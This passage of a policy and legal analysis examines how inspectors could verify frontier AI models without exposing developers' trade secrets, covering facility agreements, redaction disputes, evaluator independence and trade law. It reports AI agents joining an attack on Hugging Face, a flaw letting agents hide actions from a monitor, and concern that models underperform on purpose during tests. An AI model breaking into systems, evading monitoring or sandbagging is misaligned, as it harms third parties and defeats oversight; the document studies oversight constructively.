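The protocol therefore suggests that companies' objections are hard to overcome when inspection is expected to achieve little, not that commercial secrecy prevents inspection by itself. Inspection may achieve more in AI than in biology. Frontier training needs large clusters of specialised chips, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief. Inspectors could probably find the sites that matter. Harack and colleagues nevertheless plan for a future in which developers can spread a training run over many small data centres at little cost, and better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. AI would then be more like biology, and Firm A's objections would carry more weight.

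### What the AI verification studies recommend

Six recent studies bear on whether inspectors could check AI developers without exposing their trade secrets. They use different methods, and some cover confidentiality in more depth than others.

| Study | Method | Main conclusion for confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Literature review and 18 expert interviews; a working paper without formal peer review | States could build six largely independent layers of checks, but the technical layers need much more research before they are hard to evade |
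| Harack and colleagues | Analysis of five families of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions | States cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort, without exposing secrets |
| Scher and Thiergart | Literature review and expert discussions, applied to three policy goals | Physical access can often replace technology that is not ready |
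| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Brief informed by an expert roundtable | Some private checks are possible now, but experts disagree about hardware that rival states could trust |
| Krawec | One author's rating of 24 IAEA tools for technical, institutional, political and short-term feasibility | Confidential lists of a data centre's hardware are a sound idea, but no body exists to receive them |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Comparison of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, during a two-day research event | A treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW |

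The first four overlap in authors as well as conclusions. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Baker and the Harack reports, Aaron Scher contributed to the Harack report, and all three lead authors joined the roundtable behind the UN brief. Their agreement that private verification is achievable is therefore weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. The brief also records much deeper doubt, with estimates for verification hardware that would work between states ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

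The sharpest disagreement is over whether people should see the secrets at all. Writing later in *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) points out that code can be written to keep and transmit only what a check requires, but no one can guarantee that a human inspector will do the same. Scher and Thiergart are more willing to use human inspectors, because most of the technical methods need years of work. Baker and colleagues devote three of their six layers to human sources: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but an engineer who answers from memory may reveal more than the question requires.

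The studies disagree less than they seem to about how secure today's technology is. Harack thinks that confidential computing, which uses protected areas inside chips, is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. The UN brief warns that it is unlikely to withstand everything a state could do. Both can be right, because the technology could protect Firm A's secret from Firm B acting alone but not from Firm B backed by State Y's intelligence services. Firm A would have to plan for Firm B having that backing.

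Harack also describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic. The parties inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. This is the closest this literature comes to a trial, since the six studies themselves rest on documents, interviews and judgement.

Krawec and the Uppsala group both start from existing inspectorates but reach different priorities. Krawec gives her best rating to a public database of open-source information about AI, which would need neither access to secrets nor a treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a network that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits to investigate anomalies. Either could help reveal a large training run, but not how the resulting model scores. In the Uppsala database, treaties with many members used institutional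 inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for treaties between two states. These figures record what states have chosen, and the database does not measure how well the inspectors kept secrets.

Scher and Thiergart discuss the case closest to Firm A's. They write that one state can trust a test of another's model only if the evaluators have the right model, the process is secure for both sides, and the tests are effective. An agreement can regulate the first two conditions in detail. The third depends on the science of evaluation, which they describe as still in its early stages.

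### A facility agreement for Firm A

Suppose State X and the finding body negotiate a facility agreement before Firm A's next model approaches the trigger, with Firm A's lawyers observing. The agreement limits the inspectors to four questions: whether they have the right version of the model, what it scores, whether it is performing as well as it can, and whether it was trained on the test tasks.

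Firm A sets aside a locked reading room with no network connection. The room holds the compute records, the list of saved copies, a description of the training method and a sample of test logs. Inspectors can return to reread these documents but cannot copy them. Because Firm A chooses what goes into the room, it could leave out the log of a training run it wanted to hide. The agreement therefore lets inspectors request any record that another document mentions, if it is relevant to one of their questions.

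On the morning of the test, the inspectors name one of the saved copies, so that Firm A cannot prepare a weaker substitute in advance. Engineers load it onto machines disconnected from the rest of the company. Both sides record a digital fingerprint, which is a short number calculated from the weights. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered the weights, but it does not reveal them. The inspectors then load their tasks, so the machines hold secrets from both sides. Afterwards, both sides erase the working memory together.

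This is the weakest point of the arrangement, because Firm A owns the machines used to test the model. A technician could have altered them to give the model worse instructions or to record the tasks for later training. Technical attestation, in which hardware produces evidence of which code ran on which data, could complement the inspectors' checks of the machines. It would not reveal a better model that Firm A had left off the list.

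If the score is low, the inspectors may train a copy of the model on similar tasks and test it again. They do this on the same isolated machines and then destroy the copy. Firm A would probably want a limit on the extra training, since enough of it could create an ability the original model lacked. The agreement should set that limit beforehand, or the two sides will argue over whether a jump from 55% to 82% counts as the model's own performance.

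Before the inspectors leave, a State X official and a Firm A representative read the inspectors' notes. They can withhold a line about the proportions of the training data, but not the discovery of an undeclared saved copy of the model, because it bears directly on whether the inspectors tested the right version. Disputed pages stay in a cabinet sealed by both sides, and the inspectors may still draw conclusions from them.

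Only the inspectors' conclusions leave the site. In them, the inspectors state which version they tested, whether it is above or below 80%, the margin of error, and whether they received the access they asked for. They must also list any of their questions they could not answer.

| Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Firm A observes the negotiations | American law on chemical inspections |
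| Inspectors may request only what their questions require | OPCW and IAEA rules; the draft biological weapons protocol |
| Secret records stay in a locked room at Firm A | OPCW storage at the plant; the IAEA reads some sensitive designs on the state's premises |
| Inspectors choose the saved copy on the day | Adapted from unannounced access to centrifuge halls |
| Tests run on Firm A's machines, with the tasks hidden from Firm A | No precedent in either system |
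| Inspectors may train a copy further | No precedent; taking a sample for analysis is a loose parallel |
| The state checks notes before they leave | OPCW rules on listing and copying what inspectors gather |
| Firm A cannot suppress relevant evidence | OPCW rule that inspectors decide what enters their preliminary findings |
| Only conclusions leave the site | No precedent; both inspectorates also hold confidential records at headquarters |
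| Disputed pages stay under joint seal | Adapted from OPCW seals and on-site storage |
| Secrecy agreements have no end date, and access logs last ten years | The draft biological weapons protocol, which never took effect |

The inspectors would still know Firm A's training method when they left. The secrecy agreement in the biological weapons draft has no time limit, so it would suit Firm A better than the OPCW's five-year one, although a training method may be worthless well before five years are up. A disputed passage in the draft also allowed the organisation's own immunity to be waived after a breach. Firm A could then sue a defendant able to pay damages, which it could not do under the OPCW's rules.

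State Y would probably object most to the rule that only conclusions may leave. If its delegate doubted the result, the finding body's headquarters would have no logs to recheck. A review panel could travel to Firm A and open the sealed cabinet, but this would help only if the agreement also made Firm A keep the tested copy of the model. The finding body could also send a second team, which State Y had approved, to repeat the test with different tasks before anyone saw the first result. This would double the number of people who know Firm A's secrets, but State Y could compare two independent scores without seeing the evidence behind either.

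## What a published finding reveals and who decides on redactions

A conclusion can reveal a secret even if nothing else leaves Firm A's site. Suppose the finding body publishes that Firm A's model scored 82% on the suite and took 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train. Firm B's model reached 82% under the same conditions last year but took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Firm B now knows that a model can reach that score with a quarter of the compute.

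Firm B does not learn from the finding how Firm A achieved the gain, which may have come from a better training method, more carefully chosen data or training on another model's answers. But knowing that the gain is possible can be enough to justify searching for it. Suppose a search would cost Firm B $100 million and, if a fourfold gain is possible, would have a 50% chance of finding it and saving the firm $600 million. If Firm B had put the chance that such a gain is possible at 20%, its expected saving would be 0.2 × 0.5 × $600 million, or $60 million, which is less than the search would cost. After reading the finding, Firm B raises that 20% to 100%, which increases the expected saving to $300 million and makes the search worthwhile.

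How much a published finding reveals depends on what the reader already knows. A journalist who has never seen Firm B's figures learns nothing about relative efficiency from Firm A's. The finding body may not know what private figures a rival can compare with the published ones, so it cannot always predict what a sentence will reveal.

Evaluators already guard against this kind of leak. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, often before their release. In published excerpts from its confidentiality policy, METR (2026) asks staff to avoid saying, for example, that no laboratory has anything that comes close to doing a certain task. If someone who had seen several developers' unreleased models said this, each developer would learn that its rivals were not ahead on that task, even though the remark names no company and quotes no document.

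### Ranges and yes-or-no findings

The finding body could publish a range for the compute instead of the exact figure. If the range is 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, Firm B can conclude only that Firm A is between 0.4 and 4 times as efficient as itself, which is of little use. But if the range is 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, every value in it is below Firm B's own figure. Firm B then learns that it could become at least a third more efficient, and perhaps thirteen times as efficient. Both ranges span a factor of ten, so width alone does not protect Firm A. The finding body should also fix its ranges before it sees anyone's data, because if it draws a range around the true figure, readers can work out that figure from the midpoint.

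A finding of "met" or "not met" reveals less, although Firm B can combine it with other information. If outside estimates put Firm A's compute between 0.5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, Firm B can infer from a bare "met" that a gain of roughly two to eight times is possible. A series of findings reveals more, since "not met" in March followed by "met" in June shows how fast Firm A is improving, particularly if each finding names the version tested.

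| What the finding body publishes | What Firm B learns | What State Y cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| 82% and 10²⁶ operations | A fourfold gain is possible | The evidence behind the two figures |
| 82% and a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations | Very little about efficiency | Whether the score is unusual for that much compute |
| "Met", with the margin of error | Firm A has a model above the trigger | How far above the trigger the model is |
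| "Met" | The same | Also whether the result could be due to chance |

Withholding the compute figure hurts State Y most when the finding is "not met", because its delegate then has no reason to ask whether the model was deliberately underperforming. The finding body could add a standard sentence on whether the score was lower than the body would expect for the compute and, if so, what the inspectors did about it. This sentence would also reveal a little, since Firm B would learn whether Firm A was getting ordinary results from its spending.

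### What readers can trust under different kinds of control

Who controls a report's text also affects what readers can conclude from it. Editorial control is the power to decide a report's content, including its conclusions, emphasis and wording. A redaction removes a particular passage or figure. A right to comment lets the developer read a draft and object to it, but the evaluator decides what to change. A right of approval means the evaluator cannot publish until the developer agrees.

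Readers should treat a report as the developer's own account if the developer had editorial control, however skilled the evaluators were, but they can take the conclusions as the evaluator's if the developer could only comment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came fairly close to the comment-only arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies it covered, received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could still redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left the project silently before approving any of that information for the report. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

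A developer's right to approve publication affects what readers can infer from a series of reports. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments and find a serious problem in three, and developers block two of those three. Readers see eight reports, one of which describes a problem, and estimate the rate at 12.5% when it is really 30%, even if every published report is accurate. The option to withdraw without public notice can distort the record in the same way.

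OpenAI had the right to approve METR's June 2026 evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) explained that both sides informally understood the review to cover only confidentiality, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

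The contracts for such reviews have broad confidentiality terms. In the excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors need written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything assessors produce by using them. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. If the finding body accepted these terms from Firm A, the score it gave an unreleased model would be confidential, and Firm A could stop it from publishing the capability finding.

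Even a small redaction can remove something important. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b to cause serious harm. METR recommended, among other things, that OpenAI give clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached its "High" level of dangerous capability. METR's draft discussion of OpenAI's response mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. METR (2025) disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI asked it to remove this because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR kept its conclusion that OpenAI had only partly addressed the recommendation, but readers lost evidence of how OpenAI's account had changed, even though that evidence could hardly have helped a rival build a better model.

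### Redactions after the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed public record of redactions comes from an investigation of an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, then spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms they worked under. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

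The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They also substituted "[big]" for part of the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the activity. OpenAI removed some quantitative detail and some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators gave intellectual property as the reason in each case.

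When a report about motives paraphrases an agent's reasoning, readers have to accept the investigators' interpretation because they cannot compare it with the original words. The investigators helped by marking phrases they were unsure about. Without a more specific reason for the limit, outsiders cannot judge whether publishing only 30 extracts protected anything that 100 would have exposed.

The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This lets readers distinguish a harmless gap from a serious one, but the statement depends on the evaluators' view of what was important. Wijk and his colleagues acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

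Limits on scope can keep information out of a report without any visible redaction. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked. The investigators reported these limits, so readers at least know what the investigation did not cover.

Readers learned less from another exercise that summer, in which METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting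 its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

### The October talks

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reported that the two companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

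According to these sources, the companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. One of them said two precautions were under discussion. Company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one laboratory could not work at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings, told Reuters that information the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

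Neither precaution would fully solve Firm A's problem. An observer can stop an inspector from copying a file but not from remembering it, and an engineer may speak less freely with a colleague in the room. The bar on simultaneous work would still let someone leave Firm A on Friday and start at Firm B on Monday, when the secret is most valuable. A waiting period would help more, although a long one could deter the few people qualified for the work. The finding body could also assign separate teams to Firm A and Firm B and let only a few senior staff compare the results.

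Both sources told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

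The sources may still be right about early October, since both companies' replies described their positions when asked. Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators makes commercial sense, because a company has less reason to trust a firm it does not know. But it also gives Anthropic a veto over a newcomer's first reports, when the newcomer most needs to stay on good terms. A finding body could not accept such a probation period, because its first finding about Firm A might be the one that stops training.

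Depending on developers for money or access further weakens the evaluators' position. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its products to businesses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant commercial dealings with the laboratories they assess. METR takes no payment from developers, but it said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its need for access to non-public models gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers.

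### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The company and the researchers disagree about why it dismissed them.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or putting anything in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied ever sharing, according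 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that the dismissals were a warning to other staff not to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

OpenAI denied that safety concerns had anything to do with the firings. In a statement of 9 October, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the allegation concerned confidential information shared with an outside AI safety organisation, and adds that OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

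OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The company had a legitimate reason to act if the three mishandled information; otherwise, it punished people for cooperating with evaluators. Either way, other employees may conclude that talking to evaluators is risky, because they do not know which disclosures broke the rules. Firm A's engineers would face the same risk whenever an inspector asked them a question. A facility agreement could reduce it by protecting any employee who answers an inspector's question within the agreed scope, and by requiring Firm A to give written reasons to a neutral official before disciplining an employee for talking to inspectors.

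### How the talks ended

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, and Apollo has published the most detail about redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

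These terms are better for readers than those of the summer's monitoring review, under which evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. Transluce's terms are less useful as a template for capability findings, because Transluce cannot share results about internal-only models with the public, and those are the models the finding body would mostly be judging.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the agreements for giving OpenAI too much control over access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons that include intellectual property, and it selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. Although Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, these details come from the assessors' own announcements. According to thezvi, the three dismissed researchers also objected that the structure makes it easy for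 OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the assessors to balance deep access with security and confidentiality.

OpenAI's talks ended with evaluators in charge of their conclusions, but the company keeps considerable control over the evidence they see and publish. It is less clear how Anthropic's talks ended. In a September blog post quoted by CNBC, the company wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. CNBC also reported in October that Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits.

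### What frontier AI laws let developers remove

Some laws now regulate redactions in documents that developers publish themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

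The developer applies this test itself, and the act gives readers no procedure for contesting the result. The state's attorney general can sue large developers for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The five-year rule helps with enforcement because it preserves the text an investigator would want to compare with the published version.

Classifying a model can also reveal information about its training compute. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that publishes the required report reveals that its model passed that threshold. Firm B would learn little about most models from this, but if a model near the threshold had an unusually high score, Firm B could get the same hint of greater efficiency as it would from an exact compute figure.

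The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 listed similar grounds for redaction and added the privacy of employees and customers. It would have given state officials a fuller text, redacted only where federal law required it. Lawmakers have since amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are expected to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them.

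These rules govern the developer's own documents. If an outside evaluator writes the report, its contract with the developer usually determines what the developer can remove.

### Who should settle a disputed redaction

If the inspectors want to publish Firm A's compute figure to explain why they trust the score, and Firm A objects, someone has to decide whether to redact the figure.

| Who decides | Likely mistake | Who bears the cost | What would limit the mistake |
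|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | It withholds embarrassing or decisive facts as trade secrets | State Y and the public | A published reason for each redaction and a statement of its effect on the conclusions |
| The evaluator | It publishes a figure without realising how useful it is to Firm B | Firm A | Time for Firm A to comment, and compensation for a wrongful release |
| A neutral reviewer | She rules too slowly, or does not understand the technology | Both sides | A short deadline, technical advisers and a default rule |

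The main argument for letting Firm A decide what to redact is that it knows best what a rival could do with the figure. Developers may also give evaluators more access if they know they can remove sensitive details later. But Firm A also has the strongest reason to exaggerate the danger of disclosure, and an outsider cannot tell whether a redaction hides a valuable method or a sign that the model underperformed on purpose. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions reduces this problem without exposing the secret, but only if the evaluator can risk annoying the developer.

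If the evaluator decides on redactions, readers can be more confident that nothing important is missing. But the evaluator does not bear the loss from a leak and may not know what Firm B already has. Firm A could respond by showing inspectors as little as possible. An evaluator that depends on future invitations might also hesitate to use its power. Government licensing could strengthen its position, and California adopted a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors in September 2026, CNBC reported. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes such organisations, argues that without government oversight they could start approving whatever the laboratories want to keep them as clients.

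A neutral reviewer would read the disputed passage and hear both sides before ruling. American courts do something similar in freedom-of-information cases, where the government justifies each item it withholds and a judge may read the documents in private. Hattingh proposes a similar process for AI transparency documents. The finding body's reviewer could ask whether a specialist would learn anything new from the passage, whether the conclusion depends on it, and whether other wording would be enough. Firm A's exact compute figure probably does not need to be published, because a fixed range would give State Y most of what it needs.

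The reviewer would be another person who knows the secret, and State X and State Y would both have to trust her. They could agree in advance on a small panel that has no members from either state and whose members are barred from later working for developers. She should have a deadline of perhaps ten days, after which the finding comes out without the disputed passage and with a notice that the dispute continues. Otherwise Firm A could delay a halt by contesting every line. She should have power over only the public explanation, and the finding body should decide the conclusion. Similarly, OPCW inspectors decide what enters their preliminary findings, while the inspected state controls how secret the information is. The finding body would still have to decide when to publish, which matters to investors as well as rivals.

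Neutral review is the best of the three for a finding that could stop a company's training, because neither Firm A nor an evaluator that needs Firm A's goodwill would make the final decision on redactions. It would be excessive for a routine test report, where a right to comment and an honest redaction statement would usually be enough.

The reviewer's rulings could also reveal secrets. If the finding body normally publishes compute ranges but she withholds Firm A's because it would help competitors, Firm B will guess that the figure is surprisingly low. The agreement should fix in advance which details every finding contains, so that an omission reveals nothing about a particular developer. The reviewer would then need to rule only on unusual passages, and the published notice could use the same wording each time.

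## Legal duties to protect data given to regulators

If Firm A loses a dispute over a redaction, its lawyers will look for a law that forbids the disclosure or requires compensation for it. They will probably begin with Article 39.3 of TRIPS, which sets out governments' duties to companies that must hand over confidential test data.

### What Article 39.3 covers

The duty applies only if several conditions are all met. The table lists these conditions from the WTO text and shows how they apply to a new medicine and to Firm A's internal results.

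| Condition | A new medicine | Firm A's test results |
|---|---|---|
| The government requires the data | Yes | Yes, if State X's law compels Firm A to answer |
| It does so as a condition of approving the product's marketing | Yes | Usually no; the trigger concerns training, and Firm A may never sell the model |
| The product is a pharmaceutical or an agricultural chemical | Yes | No |
| The product uses a new chemical entity | Yes, unless the ingredient is already known | No |
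| The data are undisclosed | Yes, for unpublished trials | Yes |
| Producing the data took considerable effort | Yes | Probably |

Firm A's results fail three of the six conditions, and the duty applies only if all six are met. Because the drafters named two industries, there is little room to argue that the duty extends to AI by analogy. The duty might apply if Firm A's model designed a new drug and the medicines regulator demanded records of how the model designed it, since the article covers "test or other data" about the drug.

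Where the article applies, a government must protect the data against "unfair commercial use" and against disclosure. It may disclose the data if this is necessary to protect the public, or if it takes steps to prevent unfair commercial use. The duty to prevent unfair use still applies under both exceptions, so a regulator that publishes trial results because a drug is injuring patients must still stop competitors from using the results unfairly.

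TRIPS does not define "unfair commercial use", and Buick (2019) describes the provision's meaning as highly contested. The usual dispute is over generic medicines. The first company to sell a drug pays for the trials, and the maker of a cheaper copy asks the regulator to rely on their results. On a broad reading, this reliance is unfair commercial use, so the regulator must refuse to do so for some years. On a narrow reading, a regulator is not engaged in commerce, and the provision forbids only dishonest conduct such as leaking the data.

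Buick notes that negotiators rejected proposals to require a period of exclusive rights in test data. *The 13th Round* traces the vague wording to opposition from developing countries, led by India. According to slides from WIPO, a World Health Organization commission later took the narrow view. The slides also describe how the United States and Argentina held consultations and agreed to settle their differences over interpretation under WTO dispute rules. By 2010, neither had notified the WTO of any follow-up since 2002.

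A similar rule for AI would raise the same dispute. If inspectors learn from Firm A's logs which tools help a model perform best, and then use similar tools to test Firm B's model, Firm B gains nothing. But Firm B might want to resume training after a halt, and ask the finding body to accept a safeguard because Firm A's tests showed that it works. Firm B would then save the cost of its own tests, as the maker of a generic drug does.

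### Whether handing over the data would breach TRIPS

Without Article 39.3, Firm A has to rely on the general protection for trade secrets in Article 39.2. Its lawyers could argue as follows:

1. State X belongs to the WTO, so TRIPS binds it.
2. State X owes the duty in Article 39.2 to Firm A.
3. Firm A's data are trade secrets under that article.
4. By giving the data to the finding body without Firm A's consent, State X discloses them "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices".
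5. No exception excuses State X.
6. State X therefore breaches TRIPS.

State X's membership is easy to establish, since the United States, China and the European Union all belong to the WTO. But the finding body could not join, because only states and customs territories can be members. TRIPS would therefore place no duties on it, and a leak by its staff would not in itself breach the agreement.

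State X owes Firm A no duty under TRIPS if Firm A is one of State X's own companies, because Article 1.3 requires WTO members to give the treatment in TRIPS to the nationals of other members. The argument for a duty is stronger for a company from State Z that trains its model in State X. TRIPS is also more useful to Firm A in State Y, where it is foreign. If Firm B dishonestly acquires the secret there, State Y must give Firm A a way to stop it.

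Many of the items the finding body wants would pass the test in Article 39.2, but it is doubtful that handing them over is dishonest. An official who collects a file under a statute and passes it on as the statute allows has not broken a contract or a confidence, and is not trading in the information. National laws usually reflect this. The EU's trade secrets directive treats disclosure as lawful where the law requires or allows it, and the American trade secrets statute exempts lawful activity by federal, state and local government bodies.

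The argument is stronger if State X promised Firm A that the file would never leave the country, because the transfer would then breach a confidence. It is also much stronger against an official who gives the file to Firm B. It is harder to apply to poor security, because a finding body that takes a copy of the training method when a score would have been enough, and then loses it, has been careless but not dishonest.

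State X might also rely on the security exceptions in Article 73. These let a member take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in three circumstances. The first concerns fissionable material, and the second trade in arms and supplies for the military. Neither fits the test results of a commercial AI model. The third is a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate exception covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, so it could apply if the Security Council ordered states to hand over the data.

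In 2019 a WTO panel interpreting the same words in an older trade agreement decided it could judge objectively whether an emergency existed. A second panel applied this approach to TRIPS in 2020, in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia over pirated broadcasts. It accepted that the two countries' broken relations were an emergency, but did not accept that Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates had anything to do with security.

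The United States maintains that each state alone judges whether the equivalent exception in the older agreement applies. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* argues that the text does not support this reading. Under the panels' approach, a routine inspection under an agreement between cooperating states would hardly count as an emergency, though a sudden crisis over a dangerous model might.

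State X therefore probably does not need an exception for a confidential transfer that its own law authorises. Publication is riskier, particularly if it breaks a promise of secrecy, because it permanently destroys the secret. Even then, Firm A could not bring a WTO case itself, because only governments can bring these disputes under Article 64. It would have to persuade its home government, State Z, that the complaint was worth a dispute with State X.

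### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some newer trade agreements protect source code, the instructions that programmers write, more directly than TRIPS does. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from demanding access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has a similar rule but does not mention algorithms. Its members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain.

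Neither clause covers much of what the finding body needs. Firm A's training software is source code, but its weights (numbers the software produced), test scores and training data are not. Like TRIPS, the clauses protect only foreign owners. If American law required developers to show inspectors their training code before running it, a Canadian developer in the United States could invoke the USMCA, because the law would set a condition for using software, but an American developer could not.

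The USMCA has an exception that lets a regulatory body or court "of a Party" demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The American consumer group Public Citizen (2025) describes this exception as limited. The exception does not directly cover an international body, which is not a regulator "of" any one country. However, an American regulator could collect the code for a specific inspection and share it with the finding body. This would probably satisfy the exception if American law authorised the transfer and the finding body had to keep the code secret.

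Delegation is a less certain way to avoid the problem. The USMCA requires each country to ensure that any "person" to whom it delegates regulatory authority respects the agreement, so it evidently allows for some delegation. But it defines a person as an individual or an enterprise, and an international organisation is not clearly either.

The CPTPP clause has no equivalent exception for regulators, but it applies only to mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Firm A does not sell its training software, so the clause probably does not cover it.

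The USMCA and the CPTPP also have security exceptions that do not depend on war or an emergency. *National security and intellectual property protection of critical technologies* (Li and Kasap, 2025) notes that many recent trade agreements have widened security exceptions, which WTO law has traditionally kept narrow. An AI inspection that would not count as an emergency under TRIPS might therefore fall within the exceptions in the USMCA or the CPTPP.

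### When a government has to pay

The government may owe a company compensation even when it lawfully discloses the company's data. Under the US Constitution, the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and found that the confidentiality Monsanto could reasonably have expected for its pesticide data depended on when it gave the data to the regulator.

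| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Would disclosure take property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with release of health, safety and environmental data allowed | No |

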